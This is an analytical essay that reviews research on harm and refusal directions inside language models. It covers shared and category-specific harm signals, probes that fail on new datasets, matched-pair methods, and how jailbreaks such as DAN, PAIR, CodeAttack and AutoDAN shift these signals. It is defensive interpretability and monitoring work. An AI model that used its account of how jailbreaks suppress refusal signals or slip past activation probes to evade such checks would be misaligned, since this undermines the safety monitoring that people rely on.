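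Even if refusal had only one dimension, a model could still have several harm signals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reads a single refusal score from the activations at the last token of the prompt. From the same activations, a set of linear classifiers could tell ten kinds of harm apart, with an average AUROC of 0.937. The researchers trained and tested these classifiers only on harmful prompts, so detecting harm in general would not have helped. The activations contained information about the category of harm, though the classifiers may have relied on topic.

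The usual refusal direction also reflects something besides refusal, perhaps the harmfulness of the requests or just their subject. Joad and colleagues compared this direction, which comes from refusals of harmful requests, with the direction for mistakenly refusing harmless ones. Both use harmless requests that the model answered as the baseline, so they should be nearly the same if they measure only refusal. Their cosine was about 0.10, or up to 0.39 depending on the dataset. The direction for mistaken refusals was less stable, but its repeated estimates still had a cosine of 0.77 with each other, so instability alone doesn't explain the difference.

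Refusal may also use only part of what a model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) transplanted parts of a model's activations between matched prompts and measured how much this changed its moral judgment and refusal. Increasing the transplant from 3 dimensions to 16 raised the score for moral judgment from 0.46 to 0.66, but the score for refusal stayed at about 0.25. Counting the dimensions of refusal would therefore miss the additional dimensions that affect moral judgment, which may or may not correspond to kinds of harm.

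## The case for a shared core with category-specific parts

Harm directions for different categories overlap far more than they would by chance. Yet when Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average of those directions from hateful requests, Qwen2 changed its judgment only about half as often as when they subtracted the direction for hate. Both results make sense if the model represents each kind of harm with a signal common to all harms and another specific to that kind.

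### Splitting a direction into two parts

The earlier split of a category direction into a common part $g$ and the category's own part $u_c$ works for any shared fraction $s$ of the squared length:

$$v_c = \sqrt{s}\,g + \sqrt{1-s}\,u_c$$

The common direction $g$ is the core. Both $g$ and $u_c$ have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The cosine between two categories $c$ and $d$ is

$$\cos(v_c, v_d) = s + (1-s)\,(u_c \cdot u_d)$$

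If the categories' own parts are also perpendicular to each other, the last term is zero and the cosine equals $s$. The average cosine for hate in Qwen2 is 0.6, which would mean that 60% is shared and that each category has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, with the core.

This arrangement predicts how well detectors should transfer between kinds of harm. Suppose harmful requests of every kind are one unit from their harmless counterparts. Measured with a malware detector, the gap is 1 for malware and 0.6 for hate. Measured with a detector built on the core, it is 0.77 for both. If the examples scatter equally in every direction, the best detector for any harm is the one built for it, followed by the core detector and then a detector for some other harm, which still does much better than guessing.

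The calculation assumes that the shared fraction is the same for every category, which is doubtful. In OLMo 3, Maruyama and Pace found violence close to general harm and privacy violation far from it.

It also assumes that the categories' own parts don't overlap. With a cosine of 0.6 between categories, the shared portion would be 43% if those parts had a cosine of 0.3 with each other, and 69% if they had a cosine of −0.3. The parts specific to hate and adult content probably overlap in Qwen2, since subtracting either category's direction made the model label every hateful request harmless.

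Researchers usually estimate the core by pooling examples from all categories, so the estimate includes a little of each category's own part. With 11 categories and $s = 0.6$, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.80 with each category, compared with 0.77 for the true core. If the pooled direction is exactly the average of the category directions, the parts left after removing it from each category direction must add up to zero. For 11 leftover parts of equal length, the average cosine between them is then $-1/10$. The error is small here, but with only two categories the leftover parts would point in exactly opposite directions, whatever the model represents.

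### The same pattern in ordinary concepts

The idea of a general part plus a perpendicular specific part comes from research on ordinary concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that what distinguishes a dog from other mammals is perpendicular to what makes it a mammal. They tested this in Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

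*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in 44 vision and language models. Specific concepts had an average cosine of about 0.72 with the general concept above them, and the part each one added to the general concept was nearly perpendicular to it. For sibling concepts, such as two kinds of mammal, the added parts had a cosine of about −0.30. If categories of harm have the same structure, the cosine between two of them understates how much they share.

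But averaging alone could produce much of this. If the vector for "mammal" lies near the average of the vectors for particular mammals, their extra parts must be perpendicular to it on average and partly cancel one another. With four mammals whose extra parts are equally long, the average cosine between those parts would be about −0.33.

Perpendicular parts can also appear where they mean nothing. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis by Park, Choe and colleagues on emotions and on categories of random, unrelated objects. Joy was nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories showed the same pattern as real animal categories, and so did the animal categories in a random, untrained matrix. The paper attributes these results to a rescaling step in the original method and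 to the fact that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway.

Even a real hierarchy in the geometry might not reflect a special mechanism. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives approximately the same structure from how often words appear near each other. It reports this structure in both Gemma and word2vec, a much simpler system that learns word vectors from such statistics. A core with perpendicular parts could therefore appear among harms just because words for related harms occur together. Interventions are needed to test whether the model uses the parts.

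### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

The evidence for a shared core includes *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which divides harm more finely than CatQA's 11 categories. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 55 subcategories, such as employment scams and racial hate. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and trained the probes on its attention output, which is what the attention step adds to the residual stream. Each probe's weights $w_k$ give a direction, so there are 55 directions per layer.

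To find out how many dimensions these directions really occupy, the researchers used singular value decomposition. It finds a set of perpendicular axes, ordered by how much of the directions' total squared length lies along each one. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount along axis $k$, the effective rank is the smallest number of axes, $K$, whose amounts add up to at least a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the total:

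$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2} \ge \tau$$

In every layer except the second-to-last, the effective rank with $\tau$ at 0.95 was 1, meaning that a single axis accounted for at least 95% of all 55 directions.

That is much more sharing than a cosine of 0.6 implies. If 55 directions of equal length had pairwise cosines of 0.6, the first axis would account for about 61% of the total, and it would take 49 axes to reach 95%. The cosines would have to be about 0.95 for one axis to account for 95%.

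The harmless prompts probably explain much of the difference. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts in its subcategory and ten harmless Alpaca prompts, with apparently the same ten Alpaca prompts used for every probe. Anything that separates CatQA questions from those Alpaca prompts, including topic and style, would show up in all 55 directions. The words that the probes score highest support this suspicion. On a set of web text, the weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which have no obvious connection to harm. Average accuracy also fell from 0.90 on held-out data to 0.65 when the researchers combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench requests and school mathematics problems.

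Information about each harm also spans more than one direction. The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, and the new probes still averaged about 0.87 accuracy. Llorente-Saguer's detectors did much worse after a similar removal, but that removal used the difference in means, which makes the harmful and harmless averages equal. A trained probe's direction usually differs from the difference in means, so removing it leaves a gap between the averages that a new probe can use.

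Shah and colleagues also clustered the 55 directions by similarity and compared the clusters with CatQA's categories, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The score averaged 0.0003 and reached 0.072 at the best layer. The direction for racial hate, for example, was no more likely to be grouped with religious hostility than with tax planning. This is weak evidence against category-specific parts, because directions learned from ten prompts each are noisy and the dominant axis leaves very little other variation to cluster.

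The researchers then intervened along the dominant direction $v$, using

$$x' = \|x\|\,\frac{x - \alpha v}{\|x - \alpha v\|}$$

which pushes the activation away from $v$ while keeping its length fixed. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, the unmodified Llama already gave safe answers 89% of the time. Removing the dominant direction raised this to 91%, and so did removing all 55 directions. Shah and colleagues take the match as support for a single dimension, but both removals changed a net two answers, so there was hardly any effect to compare. Steering was far more powerful. At its best it brought safe answers to 100%, with a minor loss of accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. It also cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves its prompts, from 94% to 50%.

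Steering was less effective in other settings. In Qwen2 7B, it reduced harmful answers on JailbreakBench but didn't eliminate them, and AutoDAN attacks succeeded every time with or without steering. Steering Llama with probes from the residual stream, where most of the other researchers measure harm, gave no consistent improvement.

It is also unclear how subtracting $v$ made Llama's answers safer. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a harmfulness direction made models treat harmful requests as harmless, so one might expect less safe answers here. But singular value decomposition doesn't determine whether an axis points toward harm or away from it, so subtracting $v$ could have strengthened the harm signal. The steering could also have disrupted harmful answers in some other way, which a comparison with random directions of the same strength would have helped to rule out. The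 result is some support for a core, because one direction made Llama safer across a mixture of harms, but it provides little evidence about how much of each harm lies outside that core.

### What remains when the core is removed

Park and colleagues studied the category-specific parts directly, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their matched pairs avoid the problem of a common set of harmless prompts. For the general harm direction $v_g$, they used a further 100 pairs drawn about evenly from all 11 CatQA categories. At each layer, they subtracted from every category direction its component along $v_g$:

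$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

Here $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. The result, $\tilde{v}_c$, is the category residual, which is perpendicular to the general harm direction by construction. If the general direction contained everything that makes a request harmful, the residual would hold only the subject matter of its category, and adding it to a harmless request should not make the request seem harmful.

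The researchers added each residual to harmless Alpaca instructions and asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm. The residuals for hate and adult content increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, which include malware and fraud, had little or no effect. A second set of 100 instructions gave consistent results.

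The shared-core view therefore seems to fit some categories better than others. The model may classify malware and fraud requests as harmful almost entirely by using the general harm direction, but much of what leads it to classify hate and adult content requests as harmful lies outside that direction.

However, subject matter and harmfulness are hard to separate in these particular categories. In the representative pair for hate, one prompt mocks an ethnic group and the other celebrates it, so the residual could represent contempt for people. A model that represents a harmless request as contemptuous could reasonably classify it as harmful, and would not need a second harm signal to do so.

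Park and colleagues also tested whether the residuals make the models refuse harmless requests. They ranked the categories by the size of each effect and compared the rankings between models, with 1 meaning the same order:

| Models compared | Ranking by harm judgments | Ranking by refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

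The ranking of residuals by how harmful they look is similar across the three models, but the ranking by how much refusal they cause varies more. Adult content, for example, caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. One plausible reason is that models learn similar things about harm from similar text, while each developer trains refusal in its own way. The similarity in the harmfulness rankings is unlikely to be random noise, but it could have come from quirks in the categories or the way of writing pairs, which were the same for all three models.

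Within each model, residuals that raised harm judgments more also tended to cause more refusals (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but Qwen had two exceptions. Its hate residual raised harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0% of the time, while its illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1% of the time. The hate result fits Zhao and colleagues' claim that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, since Qwen could judge a request harmful and still answer it.

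The evidence for the refusal half of this contrast is weak. With about 100 prompts, the two refusal rates correspond to roughly one refusal and seven refusals. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so they would have missed a reply that redirected the user without using a listed phrase. They also added the residuals to more tokens in the refusal test than in the harm test.

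Scaling every residual to a common length also limits what the effects mean. A category that lies almost entirely along the core has a tiny natural residual, and scaling it up also enlarges its noise. The effects therefore show what a push of a standard size does, but not how much of each harm is shared in ordinary use.

### Why the split does not stay clean

Park and colleagues added a residual at a single layer, at the last token of a harmless request, and measured the cosine between the activations and the general harm direction at every later layer. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions did, even when the random directions were also perpendicular to general harm. The increase grew with how strongly they added the residual and was typically largest when they added it in the middle or later layers.

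This sounds paradoxical, because the residual contains no general harm at the layer where it enters. But later layers can link perpendicular directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues saw with refusal. If $F$ is what the next layer computes from the activation $h$, adding a residual $r$ changes that layer's output by

$$r + \big[F(h + r) - F(h)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the layer's response to the residual. It can point in any direction, including the direction of general harm. Suppose general harm is $(1, 0)$, the hate residual is $(0, 1)$, and a researcher adds twice the hate residual, $(0, 2)$. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the change becomes $(1, 2)$, which includes one unit of general harm.

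The other possibility is that the general harm direction turns from layer to layer. If it is $(0.6, 0.8)$ at the next layer, the original push of $(0, 2)$ has 1.6 units along it even if the layer does nothing. The increase then comes from a change in the direction used for measurement, whereas in the first case the model converts a specific signal into a general one. Directions do turn in practice, since *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* found that self-harm directions from the first and last thirds of a network are nearly perpendicular. Random directions are a weak control for this turning because they would rarely line up with the general harm direction of a later layer. Comparing each residual with the general harm directions of later layers would show how much of the increase needs no computation.

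"Shared" and "specific" describe a direction at a particular layer, so a signal that counts as specific to hate at layer 10 may count as general harm at layer 20. The residuals and the core may then be successive stages of one process, in which the model first recognizes particular dangers and later combines them. Lindsey and colleagues' findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku are consistent with this, since features for specific harms feed a general feature for harmful requests.

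An experiment with single words suggests that harm-related words affect a model's activations in more similar ways by the time it is about to reply. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added 24 harm-related words and 24 neutral ones to 96 prompts and measured how each harm-related word shifted the activations relative to a paired neutral word. At the word's own token, 70% to 88% of the squared length of the shift was specific to the word. Just before the reply, the word-specific part had fallen to 15% and the part common to all words and prompts had grown to 30%, with the rest depending on the prompt. The shifts for 21 of the 24 words then pointed in much the same direction, with cosines of 0.82 to 0.96 to the common part. But activations just before the reply also reflect the decision to refuse, so the common part may represent refusal more than harm.

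Park and colleagues' experiments are also limited because they only add residuals to harmless requests. This shows that a residual can produce a judgment of harm, but not that the model relies on it when it reads a real hateful post. *Parasite Features* (2026) points out that the first can be true without the second, since a direction may change whether a model writes a singular or plural verb without distinguishing singular from plural inputs. Removing the residual from harmful requests, while leaving the general direction in place, would better test whether the category-specific part matters. That test would also be worth running on larger models and with a different list of harms, because Park and colleagues' three models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters and their categories all come from CatQA.

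## The case that these measurements do not isolate harmfulness

A harm direction reflects every difference between the harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it, and sceptics suspect that much of it comes from wording, format or topic. If so, the angle between the malware and hate directions is poor evidence about whether a model has one concept of harm or many.

### Probes that fail on new data

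The most direct evidence for this view comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues' *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained probes on the last token's activations at the final layer of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. Their accuracy fell on prompts from other collections, by 15 to 99 percentage points according to the paper, though its table also includes drops as small as 4. The small drops are all on Dolly, another set of harmless prompts. Every probe lost at least 56 points on harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench.

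HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests here, so accuracy is the share that the probe flags. A badly placed threshold could make that share fall sharply even if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the threshold doesn't fully explain the failures, because one probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the HarmBench requests. It therefore scored some harmless prompts above every HarmBench request.

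The form of the prompts may explain this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe could do well in training by classifying questions as harmful, and would then miss a harmful command. This would also help explain why Llorente-Saguer's directions transferred so much better, since the requests in AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench are all mostly commands.

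Wang and colleagues ran several tests of what their probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on held-out prompts from the training collections. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98%. So a classifier can pass the usual held-out test with hardly any understanding of the text, although this doesn't prove that the later-layer probes used the same cues.

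A more telling test used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased the innocent versions to change their structure too. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model and source of requests | Original | Innocent, same structure | Innocent, paraphrased |
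|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged most requests about harmless topics, such as bread, as harmful until the phrasing changed. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

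That seems right about these probes, but the models may still have a better signal. The harmless training prompts came from a different collection than the harmful ones, so the probes could have separated the two sets without learning to tell a request about bombs from one about bread. In the study of OLMo 3's training checkpoints, directions from trained models handled such rewrites better than those from an untrained one.

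Wang and colleagues found that three models, when asked directly, correctly classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench requests and nearly all the harmless prompts. They take this as evidence that the models understand harm and the probes fail to detect it. This evidence would be stronger if they had asked the models about the innocent rewrites, because word counts alone are almost enough to separate the harmful and harmless prompts in the original sets.

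### A milder loss with more varied training data

Probes lose less performance on new datasets when they are trained on many sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets, trained probes on all but one and tested them on the one left out. AUROCs in four models were between 0.829 and 0.920, compared with 0.996 to 0.999 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets in training and testing. The malicious prompts included hidden instructions in emails and attempts to extract passwords, so the label covers more than harmful requests.

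These figures are well above chance, so part of the signal carries over to new sources, but how much varies a lot. At the standard threshold, the Llama 3.1 8B probe flagged 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench.

A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using Llama's activations, and 97% using sparse autoencoder features. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset is often enough to know the label. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, detection on left-out datasets got 1.75 points worse, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The signals for source and safety therefore seem to overlap, which makes it hard to remove one without damaging the other.

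Six other corrections also failed to close the gap. Removing 14 features that looked dataset-specific barely changed the AUROC, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the loss.

### How a fixed harmless set distorts the angle

Even a direction that detects harm well can give a misleading answer about how categories relate. Suppose a researcher contrasts every category with the same harmless prompts. Each category direction is then

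$$v_c = a + t_c + h_c$$

Here $a$ is whatever separates the harmless set from harmful prompts of every category, such as a difference in style. The term $t_c$ comes from the topic of category $c$, and $h_c$ is what makes its prompts harmful. Because $a$ is the same in every category direction, it raises the cosines, while differences in topic lower them.

For simplicity, suppose that style, topic and harm are perpendicular to one another, that the topics of different categories are perpendicular too, and that the three parts have lengths $A$, $T$ and $H$ in every category. The researcher wants to know $\rho$, the cosine between the harm parts of two categories, but measures

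$$\cos(v_c, v_d) = \frac{A^2 + \rho H^2}{A^2 + T^2 + H^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5 and $H$ is 1, the same harmful prompts in the same model can give very different results:

| Harmless prompts | $A$ | $T$ | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set in a different style | 3 | 1 | 0.86 |
| One set in the same style | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Prompts matched to each category in style and topic | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

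When the styles differ this much, the measured cosine barely depends on how much the two harms have in common. It would be 0.82 if they had nothing in common ($\rho = 0$) and 0.91 if they were identical ($\rho = 1$). A researcher could still read 0.86 as evidence for one harm signal and 0.25 as evidence for many.

Zhao and colleagues appear to have used the same harmless prompts, drawn from Alpaca and XSTest, to extract the direction for each CatQA category. Their cosine of 0.6 for hate in Qwen2 is therefore subject to both errors and could be too high or too low.

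### What a sound comparison needs

Matched pairs are the obvious remedy, because they make both $A$ and $T$ small, though not zero. Changing a bomb to bread also changes the topic, and a language model that rewrites the prompts may leave traces in the wording. Matching can also remove too much. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that, in one architecture, topic-matched prompts gave purer refusal directions that had no useful effect on behavior. But Park and colleagues' matched pairs gave directions that did change harm judgments in three models.

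Researchers also need to measure sampling noise. They can split each category's prompts in half, compute a direction from each half and compare the two. If these split-half cosines are $r_c$ and $r_d$, and the cosine between categories also comes from half-sized samples, then roughly

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\cos_{\text{measured}}}{\sqrt{r_c\,r_d}}$$

If two directions have a measured cosine of 0.6 and each has a split-half cosine of 0.8, their cosine corrected for sampling error is 0.75. The harmless prompts need splitting as well, because directions computed from the same harmless prompts share those prompts' sampling error. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions passed the split-half check easily, but the check can't detect a difference in style, because the style is the same in both halves.

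Causal tests are harder to pass by accident, because a direction that tracks only sentence form has no obvious way to make a model judge a harmless request harmful. The harmfulness direction did this in the reply-inversion test. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked the model whether a request encouraged wrongdoing or conflicted with ethical standards, so the effect doesn't depend on one phrasing of the question. Topic is harder to rule out than sentence form. If adding a direction makes the model treat a cooking request as a request about explosives, then "harmful" may be the correct judgment of the request as the model now represents it.

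### Asking the model to classify first

Another approach changes what the model is doing during the measurement. Tillman and Mossing found that giving GPT-4o a description of the monitoring task improved probes on its activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested which part of such an instruction helps. They added a short text after the user's request and trained a probe on the activations at the end of that text. They used 13 datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and always tested the probe on a dataset left out of training. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding no text.

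| Text added after the request | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification improved the probes on Llama and Gemma, even when the labels were just A and B with no explanation. Qwen had less room to improve. The gains were largest on datasets where the probes had performed poorly. On HarmBench, for example, Llama's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91 when the labels were "malicious" and "benign".

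The class names mattered more at a strict threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, labeling the classes "malicious" and "benign" raised the share of attacks caught in Llama by 19.6 percentage points, while labeling them "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes measure harmfulness itself.

An analysis in their appendix is more relevant to the number of harm signals. They computed a separate malicious direction for each source of attacks in Gemma. Without added text, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. When they added an instruction to classify, the average rose to 0.90. So one could find either many signals or one in the same model, on the same requests, depending on the text added before the measurement.

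Part of the increase may come from all the inputs ending in the same words, which reduces the influence of each request's last word. Even adding unrelated text raised the AUROC from 0.74 to about 0.93 when a direction from the other sources was tested on a new source. The common direction could also represent the answer a model prepares when it has to classify a request, much as a refusal direction can represent a coming refusal. The effect may be specific to Gemma, since directions in Llama and Qwen already transferred with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without any added text. The sources are also different collections of attacks rather than different categories of harm.

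### Which findings survive

The evidence still supports a weaker version of the claim that one detector can pick up many kinds of harm. Fomin's results on held-out datasets are a more realistic guide to the detector's accuracy than the near-perfect scores on familiar or similarly phrased prompts. Shah and colleagues found that 55 harm directions nearly reduce to one, but their experiment needs to be rerun from the start because differences in style between the harmful prompts and the shared Alpaca prompts could account for most of that result.

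This objection applies less to Orgad and colleagues' evidence for shared weights, because they measured whether models could still write harmful answers. However, they used the same Alpaca instructions to filter the weights for every category, so some of the overlap between the resulting sets could come from a style common to the harmful answers. The loss of harmful answers across categories is better evidence than the overlap.

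The cosines that support separate signals also need to be recomputed, including those from OLMo 3, which came from a fixed set of Alpaca prompts. The steering results from Zhao and colleagues are more robust, because a style component shared by all their category directions could not explain why the hate direction worked much better than the political campaigning direction on hateful requests. However, topic and the directions' lengths could explain some of that gap.

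Park and colleagues' category residuals are the least vulnerable to the fixed-baseline problem. If the matched pairs leave a style difference in every category, subtracting the general harm direction should remove much of it. The residuals may still represent subject matter more than harmfulness.

Researchers could test whether the categories have separate signals by adding a neutral sentence to the end of each request in Park and colleagues' matched pairs, measuring at the end of that sentence, and running split-half checks for each category. If the cosines between categories rose to about 0.9, the last words of the original requests probably caused much of the apparent separation. If the cosines stayed near 0.6 with little noise, the case for separate signals would be much stronger.

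## Harm in the request and harm in the model's own answer

Most of the harm directions discussed so far come from activations on the user's request. But a harmful request can get a safe answer. For example, a model asked how to poison a neighbor's barking dog might suggest reporting the noise instead. An innocent request can also get a harmful answer, such as when someone asks for a stronger bathroom cleaner and the model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off toxic gas.

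Many jailbreaks work by making a harmful request look innocent. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that a polite answer can also look innocent while giving detailed instructions for a crime. It therefore grades answers rather than prompts, using an outside classifier that scores several kinds of harm and keeps the highest score.

Other researchers look for a signal inside the model that marks the model's own answer as harmful. If that signal differs from the one for harmful requests, a model could have two representations of harm, even if each one covered malware, hate and fraud.

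### Four directions

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for harmfulness and refusal in both the request and the model's answer, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. In the request, they followed Zhao and colleagues, reading harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

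On the answer side, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer. They needed harmless answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers to harmful prompts, which they collected with refusal disabled. The two answer-side directions, before scaling to length 1, are

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

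where each $\bar{h}$ is the average activation for one kind of answer. The refusal direction compares two kinds of answer to harmful prompts, so much of the topic cancels. The harmfulness direction compares answers on different topics, so topic stays in.

| Directions compared in Qwen2.5 7B | Cosine at layer 12 | Cosine at layer 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness in the request and in the answer | 0.19 | 0.31 |
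| Refusal in the request and in the answer | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Harmfulness and refusal, both in the answer | 0.42 | 0.69 |

In Llama, the directions for answer harmfulness and refusal have a cosine similarity of 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. Chua and colleagues also report that the request and answer directions for the same concept match more closely in Llama than in Qwen.

A cosine of 0.31 is far above chance, but it means only 10% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.6 between hateful requests and other kinds of harmful request in the older Qwen2. On these numbers, harm in a request and harm in an answer look less alike than two kinds of harmful request.

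That comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ, and because one of Chua and colleagues' harmfulness directions comes from a single token and the other from an average over 32 tokens of different text. Adding an instruction after each request changed David and Fomin's cosines by more than this gap, so where the directions were measured could account for much of it. Topic would have the opposite effect, because both directions contrast AdvBench's subjects with UltraChat's, which would raise the cosine even if the model represented the two harms separately.

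### Refusals score higher than harmful answers

Because the cosines between answer-side harmfulness and refusal are positive, refusals score higher on average than harmful answers along the harmfulness direction. This is odd, and the paper doesn't discuss it. For example, suppose harmless answers average $(0, 0)$, harmful answers $(1, 0)$ and refusals $(2, 1)$. The harmfulness direction is then $(1, 0)$ and the refusal direction is $(2, 1) - (1, 0) = (1, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.71, close to the 0.69 in Qwen. Along the harmfulness direction, harmful answers score 1 and refusals score 2.

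With these definitions, a positive cosine always means that the average refusal lies further along the harmfulness direction than the average harmful answer. All four reported cosines are positive. A refusal is about the safest answer a model can give to a dangerous request, so this direction can't be measuring only how harmful the answer is. It may partly track whether the conversation is about something harmful, which is true whether the model refuses or gives instructions.

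### What happens during a jailbreak

Chua and colleagues then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama. With DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, the harmfulness signal stayed high at the end of the request but the refusal signal fell. With PAIR, which rewords the request until it works, harmfulness went negative and refusal rose. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, left both signals near their levels for harmless prompts.

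While the model was answering, the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks produced a signal similar to that of ordinary harmful answers. CodeAttack's signal was weaker but still distinct from that of harmless answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, even when it did not detect the harm in the request.

CodeAttack is the best evidence for this, because the harm signal was almost absent before the answer began. But the researchers plotted each kind of attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find. The answer also openly mentions what the code had hidden, so the signal could reflect the topic becoming visible.

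The evidence is weaker for their claim that refusal also returns during the answer, but too late to stop it. If the harmfulness and refusal directions have a positive cosine, harmful answers will score above harmless ones on the refusal direction too. In the example above, harmful answers score 0.71 and harmless ones score 0. The late refusal signal may therefore be the harmfulness signal measured a second time.

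PAIR is also awkward for the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, since the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway.

Other evidence suggests that much of the cause of a harmful answer comes before the model starts writing. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) intervened on different parts of the prompt and different layers, and found that the causes of harmful output were concentrated in the prompt's final tokens and the model's late layers. The paper hypothesizes that closing phrases such as "in a video game" matter because they make a harmful request seem harmless, but its closer look at how the predicted words change used only one pair of prompts.

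### Training harmfulness and refusal together

If a model can register harm and still answer, one remedy is to train it so that harmfulness and refusal rise together. Chua and colleagues did this with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. For a harmful request, the main part of the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{\text{refusal}})$$

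Here $p_{\text{harm}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ is the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. For harmful requests, the loss reaches zero when both are at least 0.5. For harmless requests, it penalizes any positive value. Training also uses the same kind of loss for answers, along with terms that teach the model to write refusals and keep its behavior on harmless prompts close to the original.

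They call this coupling, but the formula penalizes the two signals separately and does not make refusal depend on harmfulness. Still, the cosine similarity between the request-side directions rose in the layers they trained and in later ones.

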